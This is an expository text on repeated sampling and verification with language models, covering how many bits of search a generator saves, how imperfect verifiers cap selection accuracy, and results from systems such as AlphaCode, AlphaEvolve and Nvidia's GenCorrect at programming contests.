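Sutton and Lighthill both accept that a good search is an informed one, but they differ over whether people must supply the information. AlphaZero is strong evidence for Sutton's view, since it learned from its own games. Language models are a less clear case. Nobody writes their rules by hand, whereas chemists did so for DENDRAL, but the models learn from text in which people recorded their own solutions, so part of Lighthill's point about credit still holds.

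### Measuring the search that a generator saves

Let p again be the chance of success at each independent attempt, and E the average number of attempts needed. The first attempt always takes place, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search is back where it began. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = 1/p

The number of attempts a search needs can be very large, so it is easier to measure it in bits. A search that takes 2^b attempts on average is a search of b bits, and each extra bit doubles the attempts needed. If a generator succeeds once in 10,000 tries on average, the search is log₂(10,000), or about 13 bits.

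A program 200 characters long, written with an alphabet of 64 symbols, is one of 64^200 = 2^1200 possible strings. If exactly one of them were correct, a blind search, typing characters at random, would be a search of 1,200 bits. The generator would have removed 1,187 of those bits, leaving 13 for repeated sampling.

That figure is much too high, because many strings are correct. A programmer can rename variables, reorder lines or add comments without changing what the program does. If M of the strings are correct, blind search takes 1200 − log₂M bits, so each doubling of M reduces the saving by one bit.

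M can be huge. Suppose the task has an 80-character solution in a language where a single symbol turns the rest of the line into a comment. The remaining 119 characters can then be almost anything, which alone gives about 2^711 correct programs. Blind search now takes at most 489 bits, and the generator saves at most 476. In general, the length of the shortest solution limits how much a generator can save, however long the program it writes.

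The same calculation works for the earlier examples. The DENDRAL row treats all the possible molecules as equally likely, and the contest row is for a hypothetical model that is right once in 100 tries on an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers.

| Task | Blind search | Left after the generator | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-character program, one correct string | 1,200 bits | 13 bits | 1,187 bits |
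| The same, with an 80-character solution | at most 489 bits | 13 bits | at most 476 bits |
| Tri-n-hexylamine, mass spectrum only | 21 bits | 8 bits | 13 bits |
| AIME answer, right once in 100 tries | 10 bits | 7 bits | 3 bits |

A computer that tested a billion strings per second for the age of the universe would test about 2^88 strings, or 88 bits of search, enough to find a particular string of 14 characters. Ten thousand samples are equivalent to 13 bits of search. A million samples, the most that the programming system AlphaCode drew for a contest problem, are equivalent to 20 bits. So when a language model finds a program of substantial length within a million tries, the number of tries explains very little of the success. When the answer is a short number, the tries can explain most of the success, and the charge of brute force may be fair.

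Random characters are a weak baseline for this measure, since a generator that only followed the grammar of the programming language would already save many bits. Comparing a new model's p with that of an older model or a simple program better shows what the new model adds. The number of bits saved also doesn't show whether a model worked out the solution or memorised it.

### When the verifier gives a score

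So far the verifier has only accepted or rejected attempts. One that gives partial credit can greatly reduce the search. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has 10 billion combinations, and if it only opens or stays shut, someone may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, they can set the dials one by one in at most 100 tries, without knowing anything more about locks. The formula 1/p no longer applies, because each attempt uses what earlier attempts revealed.

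AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works in this way. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any candidate. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model from the Gemini family proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the changed version.
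4. The system stores the promising versions, and these become material for later prompts.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) with 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case.

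The method uses complex numbers, and the count leaves out additions. Like Strassen's, it still works when the entries are themselves matrices, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger ones. An earlier DeepMind system reached 47 multiplications in 2022, but only in arithmetic with 0 and 1. The practical gain is small, since the number of multiplications for large n × n matrices grows as n^2.792 instead of n^2.807.

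A numerical search program, not the language model itself, found the method that uses 48 multiplications. The model started with a standard version of the program and improved it. The program was scored on the fewest multiplications it reached and on how often it reached that number from different random starts. Checking the final answer takes only algebra, so the verifier was an oracle for this problem.

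DeepMind's researchers tested AlphaEvolve with parts of the system removed. Results got worse when they used only a smaller language model, and also when they stopped feeding earlier programs back into the prompt, so both the model and the evolutionary loop contributed. People contributed too, by posing the problem in a form that a computer could score. DeepMind says AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples from the language model, while FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, used millions.

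"Brute force" accurately describes the British Museum algorithm, but only partly describes Deep Blue. It fits parts of AlphaEvolve, such as the many random starts of the numerical search, but it is a poor description of how the system finds useful changes to a program, since blind edits would almost always break the code. It is also a poor description of language models that write programs and proofs by repeated sampling, because the generator does most of the search before the first candidate reaches the verifier. The remaining search may be only 13 bits, but a user still needs a verifier to do it.

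## Choosing among candidates with an imperfect verifier

A correct answer among the candidates is useful only if the system submits it. An oracle verifier makes that easy, but most tasks have only imperfect verifiers, which limit how much a system can gain from extra candidates.

### How systems choose

The simplest rule is to submit the first candidate that passes, or nothing if none passes before the budget runs out. It suits verifiers that give a plain yes or no, such as unit tests.

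Majority voting needs no verifier. The system takes each candidate's final answer and submits the most common one. The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among many different answers. But voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers can. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so AlphaCode grouped programs that produced the same outputs on the same inputs.

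Best-of-n selection scores each candidate with a reward model trained on examples of better and worse answers, then submits the candidate with the highest score. The system can also combine scoring with voting by weighting each candidate's vote by its score.

A model judge either classifies a single candidate as correct or incorrect, or compares two and picks the better one. Its verdicts vary from run to run, so systems often run it several times and average the verdicts. When the judge is the same model that wrote the candidates, the method is called self-verification.

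### The gap on MATH

Brown and colleagues tried voting, best-of-n and weighted voting on the answers of a small Llama 3 model to 128 MATH problems. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or 126 problems. The selection method that improved most went from 40.50% of problems correct to 41.41%, or 53 problems. On the other 73 problems that the model had solved at least once, the system submitted a wrong answer.

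Voting picks the answer the model gives most often, so it fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, give an example from the 2024 AIME contest. Of 200 answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to one problem, 124 were "1" and only one was the right answer, 601. Drawing more candidates would only make voting more likely to pick "1". On that year's contest problems, voting over 10,000 candidates was no more accurate than voting over 50.

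A reward model could in principle find the one right candidate among thousands of wrong ones, but it would have to score that candidate above all the others. Each extra wrong candidate is another that it might mistakenly score higher than the right one.

### The ceiling

Suppose a share p of the candidates for a problem is right. The verifier accepts a right candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A randomly drawn candidate is then both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted candidate is right is therefore

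pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make the accepted candidate more likely to be right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the full result for k independent attempts. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the verifier accepts any one candidate, the system submits a right answer with probability

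(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

As k grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the product approaches the ceiling. The table gives the ceiling for a verifier that accepts every correct candidate (t = 1).

| Share of candidates that are right | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

In the bottom row, one candidate in 10,000 is right. A verifier that rejects 99% of wrong candidates would still pass about a hundred wrong ones for every right one. It would have to reject 99.99% of wrong candidates for one that passes to have an even chance of being right.

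The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by t/f. If f is zero, any t above zero gives a ceiling of 100%, and false negatives only increase the number of attempts needed. If f is above zero, halving t lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, so an average f can mislead. If p and f are both 1% on every problem, about half of the submissions are right. If f is 100% on one problem in a hundred and zero on the others, the average is still 1%, but about 99% of submissions are right. For a system with a large budget, a few test suites that accept every wrong candidate do much less harm than test suites that all accept a small share of them.

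The ceiling matters less with few attempts. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most k times the average f, so the loss is at most 5 percentage points with five attempts and an average f of 1%.

### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple Python problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites as the grader. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

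Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. So if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, no amount of repeated sampling will let the weak model catch up. Many of the models in the study were in that position relative to GPT-4o.

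In a typical false positive, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program also cut off everything after the decimal point, but the original tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed. Much of the effect came from coding problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result, using the same HumanEval data. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both results can hold because a strong model makes fewer but subtler mistakes. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time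 with an f of 31% has a ceiling of 97%, while a model that is right 10% of the time with an f of 1.5% has a ceiling of 88%.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making when a false positive does damage, for instance because someone installs the faulty program. A correct submission earned 1 point, a false positive lost a fixed number of points, and submitting nothing scored 0. When a false positive lost 4 points, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four models compared, even though making an attempt deducted no points. When the penalty for a false positive was large enough, it was best to make no attempts.

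There is a best number of attempts because the share of false positives among accepted programs rises with the number of attempts. The tenth program for a given problem is as likely to be right as the first but, as with coverage curves, the problems that remain after nine failures are mostly hard ones.

An appendix to the paper gives figures for a small Llama 3.1 model that make this concrete. About 58% of the problems are easy, and the model solves these 87% of the time. It solves the remaining 42%, the hard ones, 13% of the time. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the attempts in order gives:

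| Attempt | Share of remaining problems that are hard | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 16% |
| Second | 83% | 42% |
| Third | 97% | 58% |

With unlimited attempts, coverage would approach 100%, but the system would submit a right program for 72% of the problems and a wrong one for the other 28%. If the harm from a false positive is four times the benefit of a right answer, an attempt is worthwhile only when more than 80% of the programs accepted at that attempt are right. In this simplified model, only the first attempt meets that threshold. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

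Stroebl and colleagues state several limits to their findings. They studied only code, and different prompts might change the rate of false positives. They didn't check whether the models had seen the standard tests in training, and they didn't try more varied sampling or have the model refine a program after it had passed. They assumed their verifier never rejects a correct program, though tests written by a language model sometimes would. They also don't know the cost ratio for any real use, and the best number of attempts depends heavily on it. At low ratios, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family. So the ceiling is a general result, but "at most five attempts" is specific to these models, tests and cost ratios.

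### Stricter thresholds and the ROC curve

A test suite has a fixed t and f on a given model's programs. With a reward model or a judge that gives scores, the user can choose how high a score a candidate needs. Lowering this threshold raises both t and f. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every possible threshold.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones at a lenient threshold, and 30% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones at a strict threshold. If 1% of all candidates are correct, then 4% of accepted candidates are correct under the lenient threshold and 23% under the strict one. But the system needs an average of about five candidates to get one accepted under the lenient threshold, and 78 under the strict one. Raising the threshold lets a system use extra samples to improve accuracy, which a fixed test suite doesn't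 allow.

Best-of-n has a similar effect without a fixed threshold, since the winning score tends to rise as n grows. With very large n, only the highest scores matter. If a few wrong candidates score as high as the best right ones, the system's accuracy still has a ceiling, which depends on the ratio of right to wrong candidates among the top scores.

*ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines accuracy on each problem, both for best-of-n and for rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one passes a threshold. Rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of compute, but the two methods reach the same accuracy with unlimited compute. The paper also proves that results at large budgets generally can't be predicted from results at small ones. A small pool contains few candidates with extreme scores, and those candidates decide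 the outcome in a large pool. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) adds the generator's coverage to this kind of analysis.

### Checking each candidate many times

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model can choose among its own answers by checking them. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 candidate solutions per question and then judged each one up to 50 times. For each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then searched the rewritten version for errors. If the leading candidates had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared each pair of them 100 times.

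| Questions solved | Single answer | Voting | Self-verification | Right answer in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 | 137 |

Self-verification beat voting on all four sets. On the AIME problem that 124 candidates answered with "1", it gave those candidates an average score of 0.36 or less and the only correct candidate 0.98. Without the pairwise comparisons, the system solved only 457 MATH questions, fewer than voting did.

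The last column somewhat overstates what better selection could achieve. For 49 of the LiveBench Reasoning questions, the answer is three words, each yes or no, so only eight answers are possible and 200 guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Still, on AIME, where lucky guesses are less likely, self-verification missed three of the 11 problems it could have solved.

Zhao and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose with the number of candidates. The analysis covered only questions that had at least one right candidate and that voting had not already solved. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution that is also clearly written, and that such solutions are easier to verify.

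The full procedure cost about $650 per question. Discarding poor candidates early reduced this to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the judge reduced it to $12, with some loss of accuracy. Each result comes from a single run.

The selection gap can be much smaller with a stronger generator and a small pool. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) drew eight patches per issue from GPT-5.4 nano on SWE-bench Verified. A single patch solved 67.0% of the issues, and at least one of the eight was correct for 79.0%. Their system chose a patch without using hidden tests, by discarding those that a model judge rejected and comparing the rest in pairs, and solved 76.4%.

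This is consistent with the MATH result. On 44 of the 128 MATH problems, the small Llama model was almost never right, so the selector had to find any right answer among thousands of wrong ones. GPT-5.4 nano was usually right the first time, and the selector had to choose from only eight patches. Doubling the pool to 16 would have raised coverage by just 0.2 points.

### Combining weak verifiers

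Several unreliable judges might do better together than one alone. Suppose three judges each accept 90% of right candidates and 30% of wrong ones, so t/f is 3. If 10% of candidates are right, a candidate that one judge accepts has a 25% chance of being right. If the judges make mistakes independently, acceptance by all three multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the chance to 75%. If they all make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 25%.

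*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system built on this idea that combines 33 reward models and model judges. A plain average of their scores works poorly because some are much less accurate than others, so Weaver gives each one a weight. Learning the weights directly would take many labelled answers. Weaver instead turns each score into an accept or reject vote, discards the least useful verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest mainly from how often they agree. It needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often candidates are right.

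Llama 3.3 70B generated 100 candidates per question. Across four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, average accuracy was 68.4% for the first candidate, 72.2% for voting and 87.7% for Weaver. Coverage was 91.9%, so Weaver closed about four-fifths of the selection gap that voting left. Weaver did less well on a harder mathematics contest, where few candidates were right, as the ceiling formula predicts.

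The gain may not carry over in full to other questions. The estimate of each verifier's accuracy assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of extra verifiers to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions. They also describe grouping questions by the observed share of correct candidates and fitting separate weights to each group, but a user without the answers wouldn't know that share.

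Iyengar used published Weaver scores to choose among candidates from an older Llama model. The top-scoring candidate was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 questions, depending on the size of the pool, but on only about 43% of GPQA's science questions. One call to a randomly chosen judge gave 46% to 49% on GPQA. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. The different questions and generator may explain part of this gap, but the gap shows that a selector's success on one set of questions is a poor predictor of its success on another.

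### Dividing the budget between sampling and checking

Every check uses computing that could have produced another candidate. Iyengar's method for dividing the budget between generating and checking starts with a pilot on problems with known answers, usually with 32 candidates per problem. The method uses the pilot to estimate how p, t and f vary across problems, then compares possible plans using the success formula. On new problems from seven benchmarks, the plans it chose were at most 0.8 points worse than the best plan in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested was at least 2.5 points worse in some setting.

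The fixed rule "always use the strongest model" lost about 12 points on MATH because a small budget was too small for even one answer from that model, though it would have covered three attempts by a smaller one. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent with one attempt solved 32.5% of the issues when it submitted its patch unchecked, but only 25.1% when it submitted the patch only if a model judge scored it at least 0.5. The judge rejected some correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt. The best threshold was lenient with two attempts and stricter with four or more.

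The pilot has to resemble the later work and use problems with known answers. A new generator needs a new pilot because its mistakes may pass the verifier more or less often than the old generator's did.

### Errors that the judges share

Taking the majority verdict of repeated checks reduces errors when a judge is only occasionally wrong about an answer, but increases them when the judge is usually wrong about it. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a majority of nine independent checks will accept it only about 10% of the time. If the judge accepts it 75% of the time, a majority of nine will accept it about 95% of the time.

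Iyengar measured how common such mistakes are. A third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Replacing one check with a majority vote of nine, each by a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio t/f fell slightly, and the system solved about as many problems as before. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer errors, nine checks cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and the system gained 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question.

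Adding a second generator often helps less than hoped, for a similar reason. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same MATH problems. Splitting the attempts between them raised coverage by only 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

Self-verification is especially prone to this problem, because a misconception that leads a model to a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. Methods that rely on the model's confidence have the same weakness, because a model can be confidently wrong. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) choose the candidate whose final part the model wrote with the least uncertainty. This did about as well as voting on seven benchmarks and, unlike voting, also works when answers can't be matched. For problems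 on which a model fails systematically, they guide it with outside information, such as hints or an expert's marking criteria.

The remedies therefore fail against shared errors when a wrong answer is common among the candidates and convinces most of the judges. Enlarging the pool then adds more copies of that answer, and adding checks strengthens the support for it. Evidence that the generator and the judges didn't already have can still help. Sunkaraneni and colleagues tested this with a fixed set of patches from another model, Qwen3.6-27B. When they gave the judge access to the code repository, its accuracy in comparing a right patch with a wrong one rose from 54% to 59%, counting ties as half. The share of issues solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, still well short of the 79.2% for which the pool contained a right patch.

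## Programming contests from AlphaCode to the 2026 informatics olympiad

Programming contests provide a very reliable verifier but limit its use. For each problem, a contestant sends a program to the judge, a server that runs it on hidden tests and reports the result. Some contests cap the number of submissions and others penalise wrong ones, so a system that has written thousands of candidates must choose a few to submit. Since 2022, AI systems have gone from slightly below the middle of the field to well above the best human contestants. The contests changed little in that time, which makes it easier to see which parts of the systems improved.

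### AlphaCode

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to hold its own against human contestants. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe language models that learned first from public code on GitHub and then from past contest problems, with right and wrong human solutions. The largest model had 41 billion parameters. For each new problem, AlphaCode works in four steps:

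1. **Sampling.** It writes up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. Past problems came with topic tags, such as "greedy", and difficulty ratings. A live contest problem has neither, so AlphaCode fills them in at random, which probably makes the programs more varied.
2. **Filtering.** It runs every program on the example tests in the problem statement, of which there are fewer than two on average, and discards the failures. This removes about 99% of the programs. On about one problem in ten, nothing is left.
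3. **Clustering.** Thousands of programs may still remain. A second model writes more test inputs, and AlphaCode groups the programs that give identical outputs on all of them. Nobody needs to know the right outputs for this step.
4. **Submission.** It submits one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten. Correct programs tend to behave alike, while wrong ones go wrong in many ways, so a large cluster is a promising one.

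To score such a system, Li, Choi and colleagues defined n@k, the share of problems solved when the system draws k candidates and submits n of them. It may choose the n using only information that contestants have. If n equals k, the system submits everything and the measure becomes pass@k, so pass@k is the upper limit. These are the results for the 41-billion-parameter model on 117 problems, with ten submissions each:

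| Candidates per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With the largest numbers of candidates, clustering helped as much as generating ten times as many candidates, and using a better model helped even more. A billion-parameter model trained without enhancements solved 15.2% of the problems with 100,000 candidates and no clustering, which was less than the large model solved with 1,000 candidates.

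DeepMind then simulated AlphaCode's participation in ten contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. The site's own judge graded the programs, which avoided the weak tests in the research datasets of the time. AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3% on average, meaning that 54.3% of participants did better. Without the limit of ten submissions it reached the top 48.8%, but its average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. The ranks also depend on how fast the system would have worked in a live contest. The 54.3% figure would have been 48.4% under the best assumption and 77.2% under the worst.

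OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that AlphaCode 2 solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile. It still sampled up to a million candidates and submitted ten.

### Two scores from one pool of candidates

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that set different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn partial credit. Contestants may make up to 50 submissions per problem, and their best score on each subtask counts.

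OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training on programming. o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and it can run code as it works. The system around it resembled AlphaCode. It drew 10,000 candidates for each subtask and clustered them by their outputs on 256 inputs, created by generators the model had written. It then ranked the clusters using a trained scoring model and the candidates' test results, with weights OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads.

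The system started with the hardest subtasks. When it solved an easier subtask, it used that solution to screen candidates for a harder subtask that included the easier one. Any candidate that disagreed with the solution on the easier inputs was almost certainly wrong.

OpenAI reported three scores:

| Submissions per problem | How the system chose them | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 |
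| 50 | By clustering and ranking | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |

The system scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile and narrowly missing a bronze medal. The same pool of candidates could also produce a score just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

The fair contest result is 213. Comparing 362 with the gold threshold mixes two sets of rules, since the human contestants didn't get 10,000 submissions. But 362 is a better guide to the results someone could expect with a good test suite they can run as often as they like. It also shows how much a better selector could have gained, since clustering and ranking recovered only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and 10,000 submissions.

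Selection also made a large difference on Codeforces, where contestants have a rating similar to a chess rating. The o1-ioi model had a rating of 1,807 without any selection. The simplest check, rejecting programs that failed the public tests, provided most of the gain by raising the rating to 2,092, and the full procedure raised it to 2,214.

### How o3 tested its own programs

OpenAI later gave the same six IOI problems to an early version of o3, a successor to o1 trained with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. This time OpenAI used no clustering or trained scoring model. For each problem, it drew 1,024 candidates from a single prompt and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. The submissions scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold. o3 didn't compete live, but the contest took place after its training data cut-off, and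 OpenAI also searched that data for the problems.

o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that solved the problem by brute force, then compared the outputs of the two. In an example that OpenAI published, o3 made random strings of up to four letters, using only "a" and "b", and ran both programs on them. The brute-force program would be far too slow for the contest's real inputs, but it is short and easy to get right. If the outputs differ, the fast program probably has a mistake, and o3 can fix it before it finishes its answer.

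One candidate from o3 may contain a whole generate-and-test loop, whereas each AlphaCode candidate was a single, initially untested program. The verifier that o3 builds misses errors that appear only on large inputs, as well as any misreading of the problem shared by the solution and the program used to check it.

OpenAI concluded that the techniques o3 had learned made hand-built selection unnecessary. The model did reach gold without it, but a better way of choosing the 50 submissions might still have raised its score.

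### Gold medals in 2025

According to the official IOI statistics, 28 of the 330 contestants at IOI 2025 won gold, which required 438.30 points. OpenAI's system scored 533.29, enough for sixth place. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI used general-purpose models without training any of them for the contest. Another model and a simple heuristic chose which programs to submit. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that within a year the model alone might outperform any scaffold the team could build.

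OpenAI didn't disclose how many candidates it drew. Nvidia researchers disclosed the number for GenCluster, their system that earned a gold-level score using gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. GenCluster drew 5,000 candidates per subtask and clustered them by behaviour (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*). The model then compared one program from each of two clusters and picked the better one. Each cluster played ten of these matches in a tournament, and the system submitted programs from the clusters with the most wins.

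They tried several selection methods on the same pool, all with 50 submissions per problem:

| Selection method | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters first | 299.87 |
| Random | 300.10 |
| Clusters whose outputs agree most with the whole pool | 314.22 |
| Tournament | 446.75 |

Ranking clusters by size, much as AlphaCode had done, was no better than choosing at random. Like majority voting, it fails when correct programs are rare. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, close to the rule that had worked for o3, was also no better than random. But reasoning length did help in choosing which program represented each cluster in the tournament. The score fell to 406.49 when the tournament used a random program from each cluster instead.

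The experiment with 5,000 candidates was run only once, so the small differences in the table mean little. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the tournament's lead of more than 130 points.

### What "10 out of 12" can mean

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours, and a program must pass every test to earn any credit. Teams rank by the number of problems solved, with total time as the tie-breaker. Each wrong submission adds 20 minutes to the team's total time if the team eventually solves that problem.

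At the 2025 World Finals, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's and Google's systems took part live online. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also report results for open models on the same problems.

| System | Problems solved | Submissions on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 10 | 14 |
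| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 10 | Up to 1,000 per problem |

The last three systems each solved ten problems, but their results are not equivalent. Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved eight of its ten within 100 submissions each. Under the ICPC's rules, a team that succeeded on its hundredth submission would have a time penalty of 33 hours for that problem, but would still rank above every team that solved fewer problems. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has only 3 billion parameters active at a time, and its result partly reflects how much a small model can gain from being allowed many submissions.

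OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on its first submission for each. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* (2025) described these as "first-try correct solutions" by GPT-5, which is easy to misread as pass@1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote candidates, and the experimental model chose which to submit, so a first submission may be the best of many candidates. The experimental model solved the hardest problem itself, on the ninth submission.

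In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, one contestant accepted that the submission counts ruled out abuse of the judge, but asked how many solutions the systems had generated and whether they had tested them locally. Google answered the second question for its own system. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted solutions were correct but didn't validate the system that produced them.

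The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed 2.0 Pro wrote eight independent programs per problem, without tools or feedback, for five ICPC contests from late 2025. At least one of the eight was correct on 73.02% of the problems, which would have been enough for gold in all five contests. This is a pass@8 score, but a human team could plausibly make eight submissions on a problem.

### GenCorrect and the 2026 olympiad

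By July 2026, an OpenAI system had beaten the world's best contestants in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, as Understanding AI reported in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) that the system made several failed attempts at the two hardest problems and needed about three hours for one and longer for the other. An OpenAI researcher described the system as a model with a small harness for using more computing power.

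Nvidia's run at IOI 2026 is much better documented. The contest took place in Tashkent in August with 375 participants (Zhong 2026, *IOI 2026*). Nvidia's system scored 535.4 points, above the best contestant's 498.27 and the gold threshold of 361.12.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, call their method GenCorrect. It spends the 50 submissions in five rounds of ten. In each of the first four rounds, the system

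1. generates 200 candidates and discards those that don't compile,
2. picks ten that differ from one another as much as possible,
3. submits them and receives the judge's score on each subtask, and
4. puts the best scores so far into the next prompt, along with three earlier programs.

The three programs have different purposes, which are to preserve the subtasks already solved, target the ones still missing, and keep the next candidates varied. If one program earns full marks on the small inputs and another handles a special case, the model can see both and try to write a program that solves the whole problem.

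For the last round of the live run, the system generated 1,000 candidate programs. Since it could not use any more feedback from the judge, it put more effort into choosing which to submit. The model wrote input generators and a scoring script, and the system submitted the ten the script ranked highest.

The judge's scores are legitimate information, because human contestants see them too. They also help a lot. On the 2025 problems, the general version of the same method averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. Feedback doesn't account for all of that gain, since each round also adds ten submissions. With no limit on submissions, 200 independent candidates scored 505. GenCorrect did about as well with a quarter of the submissions, although it generated 1,000 candidates.

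Feedback was less useful on the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program passed. Without partial credit, the search takes much longer. The average number of problems solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6 after two rounds and then stayed there.

Nvidia also stored the model's numbers less precisely so that it could draw more samples. This lowered the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points, but made it 3.7 times as fast. That trade is sensible for a system with a judge and a time limit, but a user who wants a single answer and can't check it would be better off with the slower, more accurate version.

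Nvidia's system ran unofficially, without registration or IOI supervision, and its score doesn't appear in the rankings. Ficek and colleagues say it ran during the contest, before the problems became public, with the same time limits, submission limits and ban on internet access as the students. Because it had up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, they describe the run as a comparison of systems under the same rules but not with the same resources.

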